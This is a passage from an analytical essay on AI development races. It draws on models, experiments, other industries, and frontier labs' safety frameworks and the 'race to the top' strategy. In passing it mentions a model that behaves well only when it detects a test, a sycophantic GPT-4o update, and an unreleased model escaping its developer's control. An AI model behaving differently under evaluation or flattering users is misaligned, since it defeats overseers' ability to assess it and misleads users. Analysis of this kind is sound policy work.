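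- If all three labs keep to the slow pace, each can expect about 1.6 units.
- If one races at 50% while the others stay slow, it gets about 2.2.
- If all three race, each gets about 0.5.

By Gan's numbers, a lab that cheats undetected for the whole takeoff gains 0.6 units, while one whose cheating immediately sets off a race loses 1.1. On these figures, the labs have a very good reason to slow down together, but whether they do depends on how long one could cheat before the others noticed.

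The shared danger can have no effect on a developer's decision if developers don't expect their rivals to respond to what they do. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the catastrophe cancels out of the conditions that determine when a developer moves. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead regardless faces the danger whether it comes first or second, so it might as well try to come first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger doesn't cancel out, because one firm's restraint can lead the other to slow down, which removes the danger for both.

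The two models also differ on what a lab achieves by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's, the danger depends only on the most advanced firm, so a firm that isn't in front removes none of it by pausing, and a leader's slowdown helps only until another firm overtakes it. In Gan's, each lab is a separate source of danger, so one lab's near-halt cuts the risk by 14 points even if nobody follows. Separate sources seem more realistic for a loss of control, since any lab with a sufficiently capable model could have the accident. However, the most capable model probably adds more than a third of the risk, so Gan's equal split among three labs may overstate how much a lab that is behind achieves by holding back.

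Developers don't choose how much safety work to do in either model. The threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises by itself, and the safety share in Gan's is fixed. In both, as in the one-shot models, all competitors have the same aims.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about two countries, adds detection and response. It finds that a pause becomes harder to sustain as it goes on, because computing power keeps growing and a country that cheats later can advance faster. In the paper's example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a paused leader if it breaks the agreement on the first day, but under 6 months if it waits two years. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms' top speed stays the same, so this problem doesn't arise. For real developers, monitoring that is fast enough when a slowdown begins could be too slow by its second year.

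## Does competition reduce safety work in practice?

Models of AI races assume that a developer can gain speed by giving up safety, and calculate how much it will give up. Three kinds of evidence help test whether people and companies behave this way. Experiments can isolate the effect of a rival, but the players risk only a few pounds. Studies of other industries and sciences cover real decisions with money, careers or lives at stake, though none involves a technology that might resist its makers' control. The AI companies' records are the most relevant, but they are patchy, and so much changed at once in 2025 and 2026 that it is hard to tell which changes competition caused.

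### Racing in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. From the fifth round onwards, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

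The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

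The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe choices. The results supported neither prediction. After the first round, players chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

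The 10% group chose it more often, 64.0% of the time. However, the researchers added this group after seeing the earlier results, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference in choices wasn't statistically significant in the regressions, which covered 338 players and controlled for nationality, age and other characteristics.

The payoffs may help explain why a 90% risk deterred so few players. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a single unsafe choice wins outright. Even with a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player can expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both play safe throughout and split the prize. But if both players choose unsafe development in every round, each can expect only about 7 points.

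Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest was that players tended to follow their rivals. Among players who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just made one. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would produce the same pattern even if players didn't react to each other. In a separate analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

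The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. In a simpler version, players who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices, but that difference wasn't significant.

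The game also differs from AI development in that an unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, and only if that player won. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can show how people behave during a race but not whether racing makes them less careful.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. People chose it 56% of the time. In races with three to five players, adding competitors had no consistent effect.

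These percentages don't rank the models by how safe they are. The researchers tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they told it how each option would affect its progress, payoff and risk, its share of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%.

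The prompt also changed how GPT-5-nano responded to falling behind. In the larger races, it normally made unsafe choices more often when it was last (33%) than when it was leading (20%). When the prompt described an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the pattern reversed, to 50% when it was last and 63% when it was leading. Language models are therefore poor stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

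In *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, Tiokhin and Derex (2019) isolated the effect of competition by comparing people who had a rival with people who didn't, using 260 participants. Each player saw a grid of 25 black tiles and had to guess whether more of them were yellow or blue underneath. Players could uncover tiles one at a time before guessing, so they had to choose between speed and accuracy. Some gained a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. Others also had a competitor, and scored nothing if the competitor had already guessed correctly.

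Players with a competitor uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing and were 7 percentage points less likely to be right. To test whether competition made people work harder, another version required players to solve a sum before uncovering each tile. Those with a competitor were again 7 points less accurate, and there was no sign that they solved the sums any faster. This is stronger evidence than the patterns in the AI race game, because Tiokhin and Derex varied competition directly and the journal approved their plan before they collected the data.

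### Scientists who fear being beaten

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and they race to publish first. They deposit the structures in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which includes objective scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these scores to test whether this competition leads to worse work.

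They estimated how important each protein would seem to a scientist starting work on it, from details such as its organism and the number of earlier papers about it. Then they compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with those at the 10th. Teams were 60% more likely to race each other on the more important proteins. Scientists finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

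Important proteins might also be harder to work on, which could explain the lower quality without any racing. Hill and Stein therefore looked at publicly funded groups whose job is to cover a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so being first matters less to them. Their work on important proteins was also worse than their other work, but the gap was smaller than among other researchers. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two gaps to competition. By this measure, competition shortens work on an important protein by more than four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. They think the true effect on quality is probably larger, because the publicly funded groups may compete a little too.

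They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined having promising early results. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told they probably had no rival. The threat of a rival lowered an index of planned quality checks by only 3.4%, but it lowered plans to repeat the main experiment or run extra ones by 5% to 10%. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most other fields.

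So the biologists expected to cut about a third of the time but very few of the checks. An AI developer could likewise keep every test on its list but spend less time on each, and outsiders who saw only the list wouldn't notice.

Later teams made up about three-quarters of the lost quality, but usually had to repeat the experiments. Hill and Stein estimate the cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. *Race to the bottom*, their earlier summary of the research for Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), suggests reducing the reward for being first. Several journals already do this by agreeing to publish work from teams that were narrowly beaten to publication. OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause relied on the same idea. But losing control of an AI may be harder to correct than a poor protein structure, because the developer may not get a second attempt.

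### When competition makes things safer

In 2006, England's National Health Service began offering patients a choice of at least five hospitals, and paid hospitals according to the patients they treated. The economists Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found that heart attack patients were then more likely to survive where hospitals faced more competition. According to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), the hospitals facing the most competition had a 30-day survival rate 2.3 percentage points higher than those facing the least. They didn't spend detectably more.

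How hospitals earned money seems to have mattered. NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes* explains that the reforms fixed the price of each treatment, so a hospital could attract patients only by offering better care. During the 1990s, English hospitals had competed on price as well. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper found that more competition in that period appeared to go with higher death rates after heart attacks.

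AI companies compete on price, speed and capability, all of which customers can judge more easily than the risk of a catastrophe. Their market is therefore more like the English hospital market of the 1990s than that of 2006. Hospital patients also benefit personally from safer care, whereas much of the danger from advanced AI falls on people who never bought it.

American nuclear power is closer to AI in that an accident can harm people far from the plant. Around 2000, about half of the country's nuclear plants moved from regulated prices to competitive electricity markets. Hausman (2014) compared these plants with those that stayed under regulated prices and found that the plants facing competition became no less safe, and perhaps safer, although critics had expected their owners to cut corners. These plants had fewer fires and unplanned power changes, their workers received less radiation,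 and they produced considerably more electricity.

Hausman's explanation is that a running nuclear plant earns a lot of money in a competitive market, so owners had good reason to improve maintenance and avoid safety problems that would shut it down. But this incentive depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that limited liability gives owners too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, and that her data can't measure the risk of one directly.

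Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the data on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller improvement, which was no longer statistically significant if they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*. The improvement is therefore doubtful, but neither analysis shows the feared decline in safety.

Competition seems to do the least harm, and sometimes helps, when carelessness quickly costs a company money. Nuclear owners lose income when a regulator closes a plant, and English hospitals lost patients when their care was poor. In most countries, nobody has comparable authority to shut down an AI model, and a developer can cut its safety work for months without losing customers.

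### What the AI companies did

OpenAI gave some testers six months to examine GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess its newest models. People familiar with the process blamed pressure to keep up with competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

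OpenAI had no close competitor while it was testing GPT-4, so competition may have shortened its later tests. But those tests may also have been shorter because most later models were much smaller steps than GPT-4 and because automated tests are faster. Separating these explanations would require knowing how many dangerous behaviours the shorter tests missed, and the time spent on testing doesn't show that.

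Some safety reports also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, describing it as experimental, and published its safety report about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report because it didn't consider the model frontier. Competition probably made both companies keen to release quickly. But writing up finished tests takes little time compared with building a model, so the lack of a firm legal duty to publish may explain the late and missing reports just as well.

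Developers publish little about how much computing power and how many staff they devote to safety. In 2023, OpenAI publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on the control of superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

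Leike knew the company well, but he had also been on the losing side of an argument about its priorities. His testimony is good evidence of commercial pressure, but it doesn't show how much of that pressure came from competitors, since a company without rivals would still want to sell products. Even complete figures on safety work could be hard to interpret. A company that doubles its safety staff while tripling the rest of its workforce does more safety work in total but less in proportion to its size.

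The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that also helped to fund the AI race experiment, publishes an index in which outside experts grade the companies on safety. In July 2025, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. OpenAI got a C, Google DeepMind a C−, and Meta and xAI each got a D. The experts graded the companies against their own idea of good practice, so the low grades don't show that competition made any company less careful. The differences between the grades may be more informative, because all five companies were in the same race and some were still more careful than others.

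The clearest sign that competition affects safety work is in the companies' own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promised to announce any such change and to check that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic had narrowed its promise to delay dangerous models, which now applies only while it believes it has a significant lead. Both companies refer to competitors in the rules themselves, so the link to competition is explicit, but the rules don't prove that either company has been less careful.

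A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed another way competition can weaken restraint. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI made public its own agreement to supply the military with models for use on classified networks. The company maintains that it has many of the same worries as Anthropic, but critics argue that its contract still permits many military uses, among them the surveillance of Americans. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the Pentagon would have had more reason to accept its conditions.

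Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the labs "succumb to the incentives". He also blamed them for the race, saying they had spent years stalling regulation when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. If he is right, the competition is partly a result of the companies' own choices. But they don't always choose speed. OpenAI, for example, paused training for two weeks.

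Many experts share Tegmark's concern about racing, but the ratings that Saeri and colleagues collected are opinions and can't confirm it. The definition of the risk already included the claim that racing makes companies more likely to release unsafe systems, so the 272 experts judged only how much harm this would do.

### What rewards a careful company?

A company may have to pay for the harm it causes. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The lawsuit probably contributed to this decision, although politicians and journalists were also pressing the company.

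Liability works best when victims can identify the cause and the company can afford to pay them. A catastrophe could cost far more than any developer is worth, so damages would cover only part of the loss. Hausman found the same weakness in nuclear power. In Choi and colleagues' model, higher liability made both firms wait instead of launching too early, but this result is limited because a real company can't pay more than it has.

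A good reputation can bring in customers. Anthropic lost a very large customer when it stood up to the Pentagon, but in the following days its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. This suggests that some consumers will reward a company for turning down business on principle. However, a few days of downloads are weak evidence of lasting revenue. The dispute also gave Anthropic a great deal of free publicity, and it concerned weapons and surveillance, not how thoroughly the company tests its models.

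Business customers have a more lasting reason to care. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts loses money if the agent makes mistakes or leaks data, so it should be willing to pay more for a reliable one. Some of the work that makes an agent reliable, such as training it to follow instructions and testing it against attackers, also makes it safer. But a customer can't easily tell whether a model behaves well only because it detects signs of a test.

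Customers also have no direct influence over models that a developer keeps for its own research. If one of Anthropic's unreleased models escaped the company's control, the accident would happen before any customer could choose a safer product.

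## How could taking part in the market make rivals safer?

The market rewards careful AI companies only weakly and unevenly. A company following the market-shaping strategy tries to strengthen those rewards from inside the industry by making careful practice something its competitors have to match. Anthropic has worked out this strategy in the most detail and has changed its account a good deal since 2023.

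### From research laboratory to role model

Anthropic first defended training frontier models as necessary for research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said the company expected many of the most serious problems to appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge and correct its own answers using written principles. Renting access to another company's model wouldn't be enough, because researchers need a model in-house to retrain it or study its inner workings.

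Anthropic's essay said little about influencing rivals. The company suggested that other developers might have a reason to invest in safety research if it also made models more valuable. The researcher Andy Matuschak objected in *Anthropic*, his notes on the essay, that it never explained why other companies would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. He also found no discussion of the incentives of founders, funders and employees, which he expected to favour speed.

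Anthropic (2023) gave a more specific answer six months later, when it adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy on September 19, 2023. The company committed to stronger safeguards as its models gained dangerous abilities. In its announcement, it said it hoped other leading developers would adopt the same standard and create a "race to the top". A developer that can't release its next model until the safeguards are ready has a commercial reason to finish them quickly, so some of the effort it puts into being first would go into safety.

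In his November 2026 essay, Amodei uses the phrase more broadly, to mean any "market-like forces" that spread responsible practices, not a contest to build safe AI first. Success therefore depends on what rivals do, and the strategy would have worked even if Anthropic finished third, as long as the other companies were careful too.

The strategy also depends on safety being moderately difficult to achieve. In 2023 Anthropic considered the possibility that existing methods were already close to sufficient, in which case its example would matter little. It also considered that nobody may be able to make very advanced AI safe. Spreading good practice would not help in that case, and the company thought its job would be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm.

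### How a practice could travel

A profit-seeking rival copies a practice if it expects to gain more than the practice costs. To use invented numbers, suppose it loses 20 recruits a year to a more careful company, and each is worth $1 million to it. It should be willing to spend up to $20 million a year to win them back. That would pay for a good reporting system for worried employees, but not for holding back a major model for a month, which could cost hundreds of millions. Cheap and visible practices will therefore probably spread more easily than practices that delay releases.

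The simplest way for a developer to make rivals safer is to publish its safety research. Rivals can read a paper for free, and will use the method if it works on their own models and doesn't make them slower or less helpful. Methods that improve the product are the most likely to spread. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, partly because it makes chatbots more useful. In 2023, Anthropic acknowledged that people disagreed about whether this was safety research, and maintained that it was. The company generally keeps its capability research private to try to help rivals with safety without speeding up their progress, but a method like this one helps with safety and also speeds up progress.

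Amodei emphasizes hiring most as a way to influence rivals. He says Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in it. He doesn't name a practice or a company, so nobody can check the claim, but it is plausible because AI companies compete so hard for researchers.

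The Substack writer Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea, but he points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever Anthropic is proud of, so rivals may overestimate how much recruits care. He still thinks the effects are usually good. Candidates' influence also depends on how much companies need them, which could change now that AI agents do so much of the research.

Customers and journalists can also put pressure on a company when they can see what is wrong. In 2025, users complained after an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter them heavily. Altman admitted that it had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*), and OpenAI hurried to fix it. Users noticed the fault within days because it was in every conversation, but they would not have the same chance to notice that a model could help someone make a pathogen.

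Revenue works less directly, by paying for safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic's sales grew from $100 million in 2023 to a rate of about $10 billion a year in late 2025, according to *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026). But *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* includes the argument that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or large parts of its lead, for its mission. This route works only if enough of the income reaches safety research and the research helps companies other than Anthropic.

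A leading developer can also speak to lawmakers with authority, since it knows what its models can do and critics can't easily accuse it of wanting to hurt its own industry. At the UK's AI summit in November 2023, Amodei hoped that governments would turn the best parts of the companies' policies into testing and auditing rules, according to *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. Anthropic expected that if its own tests showed a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, it would add safeguards and use the evidence to persuade other developers and governments to act.

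That part of the plan mostly failed, as Anthropic (2026) admitted in February when it revised its policy. Its models had come close to several thresholds, but the company often couldn't tell whether they had crossed them. In biology, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company can reasonably be cautious when it is unsure of the risk, but that uncertainty is unlikely to persuade a government to restrict an industry.

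Anthropic has also asked for less than its argument implies. Amodei wrote in June that until 2026 the company had concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data about AI's effects on jobs. He called these insufficient but said they were all that had felt possible. Williams and Freund pointed out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, that a company that blames competition for its limited commitments should push harder for rules that bind everyone. Amodei does ask for more in his November essay, including compulsory audits and limits on how fast developers may advance.

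### Leading and following

Amodei calls it a "real tension" that leading strengthens the strategy but also speeds up the field. A rival losing customers to a more capable and more careful competitor can respond by improving its safeguards, training a stronger model, or both.

So even if the strategy works best for the leader, a company shouldn't necessarily try to lead. Suppose that leading lets a careful company reduce the danger from its rivals by 5 points but adds 3 by making everyone hurry, for a net benefit of 2. If it stayed a close second, it might reduce the danger by 4 points and add only 1, for a net benefit of 3. The better position depends on how much extra influence first place brings compared with how much extra haste, and nobody has measured either. Mowshowitz similarly argues that Anthropic is running a race to superintelligence alongside its race to the top, and that it could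 pursue the race to the top from second place in the race to superintelligence.

Dubach argues that the more contracts Anthropic wins, the less incentive its rivals have to copy its practices. This seems true of practices that would put them further behind, such as longer tests before release. But rivals seem to have more reason to copy a practice that customers visibly like when the company using it is taking their business.

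Anthropic's founding may also have accelerated the field, which would count against the strategy however well it works.

### The spread of safety frameworks

The case that supporters cite most often is the spread of written safety frameworks. In a framework, a developer names the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. METR, then called ARC Evals, came up with the idea in 2023, and Anthropic credited it at the time. Anthropic was the first company to publish one. The dates for the others come from *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025) and a count that METR made in March 2025:

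| Company | Published its framework | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | September 2023 | – |
| **OpenAI** | December 2023 | 3 |
| **Google DeepMind** | May 2024 | 8 |
| **Magic** | July 2024 | 10 |
| **Meta** | February 2025 | 17 |
| **Naver, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft), Nvidia** | By March 2025 | Up to 18 |

Anthropic counts this as a success for the race to the top, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed "within a few months". That is a fair description of OpenAI's timing, but it understates how long Google DeepMind took.

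However, governments were asking for the same thing. On October 27, 2023, five weeks after Anthropic's policy, several leading companies published safety policies at the request of Britain's technology secretary. The request covered nine areas, including "responsible capability scaling", according to the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). At a summit in Seoul on May 21, 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta, promised the British and South Korean governments that they would each publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

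Meta published its framework about a week before the deadline. The Center for AI Policy observed that Meta hadn't done so entirely by choice. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a forum post from that week, correctly predicted that several more frameworks would follow from companies trying to look as though they had kept their promise. Competition for staff or customers may have influenced Meta's decision, but the deadline explains the timing much better. Dubach suggests that shared pressure from regulators could even explain why the earliest frameworks resemble each other.

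OpenAI's framework is the best evidence for Anthropic's influence because it appeared five months before the Seoul promise. But OpenAI may have been responding to the earlier British request or drawing on METR's idea, which was available to everyone.

New laws can't easily explain the first wave of frameworks. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, became law in September 2025, after all twelve companies had published theirs. The European Union's code of practice, which asks its signatories for a framework, dates from July 2025. Some companies may have been preparing for European rules they expected, but the laws are probably more a result of the frameworks than a cause of them. Williams and Freund think the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the European rules and New York's RAISE Act, and that many companies modelled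 theirs on Anthropic's.

The Seoul promise shows the same influence. In the agreement, copied in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies promise to set thresholds for intolerable risks, explain how they will stay below them, and in extreme cases not develop or deploy a model at all. These commitments are very close to what METR had proposed and Anthropic had adopted. Anthropic's example could therefore have reached Meta through two governments. This would support the claim that careful companies can shape the rules, but it would be little evidence for the "market-like forces" that Amodei emphasises.

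Neither route reached every company. Four more companies later joined the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to twenty. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six of them that had published no such policy: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

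Dubach proposes judging the whole strategy by whether safety practices spread faster than capabilities. He thinks the evidence up to May 2026 leans towards capabilities spreading faster, and the dates above support him. Openly downloadable models were only three to six months behind the frontier in September 2026, whereas Meta took 17 months to publish a policy. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years and describe different tasks. But matching a model is harder than writing a policy, which makes Meta's delay look worse.

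### What the companies copied

A company can copy the name of a practice and leave out most of the content. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that all twelve frameworks had some form of accountability and some form of safeguard on released models. But only nine had thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and only eight had conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework had neither, and it covered harms such as malware, insecure code and illegal discrimination rather than the catastrophes that Anthropic had written its policy to prevent.

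*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the twelve frameworks in much more detail, scoring them against 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Combining the best score that any company achieved on each criterion gave 54%, so a company could score three times the median by copying what its competitors had already put in writing.

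These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Stelling and colleagues' standard is also very demanding for an industry this young. But the gap between 18% and 54% doesn't depend on comparing AI with nuclear power, since the companies themselves set the higher figure. After two years of a supposed race to the top, most of the best practices had not spread.

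The gap was widest in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them, where the median was 20% and the combined best was 75%. METR found some kind of accountability at all twelve companies, yet seven scored zero for internal audit. Since its first policy, Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves training and release decisions and oversees the policy. No other company scored above 25% for such a post, and eight scored zero. The other companies also had no clear equivalent of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which sits outside the board and receives the company's safety reports.

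Appointing an officer costs almost nothing compared with training a model, so money can't be the obstacle. More likely, executives don't want to create someone who can overrule or embarrass them, and few recruits or customers choose a company for its governance structure. Anthropic has also been slow to copy its rivals. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews risks and advises management, while Anthropic scored 10% on the same criterion.

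Some costly safeguards did spread. In May 2025 Anthropic activated a set of protections that included classifiers, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, and that block help with biological or chemical weapons. By August, only three months later, OpenAI was describing similar working safeguards in its safety report for GPT-5. But OpenAI may have developed its protections independently. Earlier in 2025 it had reported that its deep research models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and its own framework required safeguards once a model could do this.

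The spread of embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's, is easier to trace. Anthropic committed to them in the autumn of 2026, when Amodei published the first of his pacing essays, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment. The White House accord encouraged similar steps. Mowshowitz praises both companies but reports that neither has given evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

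Companies can also copy each other's weaker standards. Between February and August 2025, xAI removed a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places in its framework. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so it could stop applying if another company's model made the same catastrophe possible. Stelling and colleagues warn that when companies measure themselves against one another, one company lowering its standards gives others a reason to lower theirs.

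Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But in the same revision, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it has strong evidence that the safeguard is more effective and the cost is similar. Williams and Freund encouraged other companies to make the same promise.

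Defenders of the frameworks can fairly argue that even a vague document is useful. Outsiders noticed xAI's change from "would" to "may" only because xAI had published both versions. Each company that adopts a practice makes it harder for the rest to call that practice impossible. Anthropic says that its policy made its staff treat safeguards as a requirement for release, and that this led them to build better classifiers sooner. These benefits are real but smaller than the phrase "race to the top" suggests.

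### A race without a floor

Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI until late 2024, called the race to AGI a "very risky gamble" after he left. He accepts that competition can make companies safer, and gives OpenAI's rush to repair GPT-4o as an example. But he argues that pressure to be safer doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely, which he calls the adoption problem. If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, it isn't enough for most developers to be careful. He cites Meta's 17 months as a sign of how slowly the last developers follow.

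Suppose five developers each have a 70% chance of adopting adequate safeguards, independently of the others. The chance that all five do so is about 17%. If a race to the top raises each developer's chance to 90%, the chance that all five adopt them rises to 59%, which still leaves a 41% chance that at least one developer is unsafe. Adler concludes that a race to the top also needs a legal minimum for safety.

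The rankings support his concern about stragglers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a substantial gap between the top three companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) and the rest. The same three still led in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), while Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, and Mistral was last. A ranking can't show whether the whole field is getting safer, because one company can rise only if another falls. But if competition were raising every company's safety standards, the gap between the top three and the rest should have started to close.

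Anthropic doesn't really dispute Adler's conclusion, and Adler acknowledges that, as far as he knows, the company has never called the race to the top sufficient. In 2023, Amodei wanted governments to build on the companies' policies, and he writes in his latest essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed. The disagreement is more about emphasis. Adler fears that a company that advertises the race to the top can leave the public thinking that competition will take care of safety.

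The existing legal minimum is low. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A developer can also reduce its risk of fines by promising less, since the law holds it to what it wrote. Anthropic now has a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz describes these as one submission for the law and another "for real", and expects that less willing companies such as xAI or Meta could satisfy a reporting requirement without doing much. A higher legal minimum would have to specify some of the safeguards itself, or give someone other than the developer the power to judge them.

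### How high is the top?

Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Anthropic's own standard is "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, which would remain a problem even if every rival copied Anthropic perfectly. If he is right, the strategy would produce several companies that are equally unprepared for superintelligence, and they would reach it sooner because they were also racing on capability.

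The frameworks are weakest on the safeguards that matter most. In Stelling and colleagues' assessment, the median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI was 6%. Anthropic's framework said the company would develop an "affirmative case" that such a model was safe, but didn't explain how. Google DeepMind said it was researching approaches. Nobody has a solution yet for rivals to copy. Security has a similar problem. In February Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND that found protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

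Amodei answers that careful work can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes the risks can be made so small, or of how Anthropic would find out that he was wrong. This is a serious question because a company that couldn't tell whether its models had crossed a threshold in biology, where it could run laboratory trials, may find it even harder to recognise when it should stop building superintelligence.

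A more modest defence of a race to the top is that safety standards can rise over time. Safeguards that would fail against a superintelligence may still prevent a terrorist from using today's models, and they give researchers practice for safeguarding the next ones. Other companies can also raise the standard. OpenAI overtook Anthropic on risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, which is what a race to the top should produce. Under its new promise, Anthropic would have to try to match any safeguard that OpenAI does better, although Anthropic decides whether the evidence is strong enough and whether the cost is comparable.

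## Can a developer reduce risk by choosing when to move?

A company that stays in the race can choose when to train a model, when to sell it and when to stop and check its work. It can stay slightly behind the leaders, hold back a finished model, sell nothing until the end of the race, or get ahead and use the lead for safety work. AI companies have tried or planned all of these, and two companies have written rules about waiting.

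### Staying just behind

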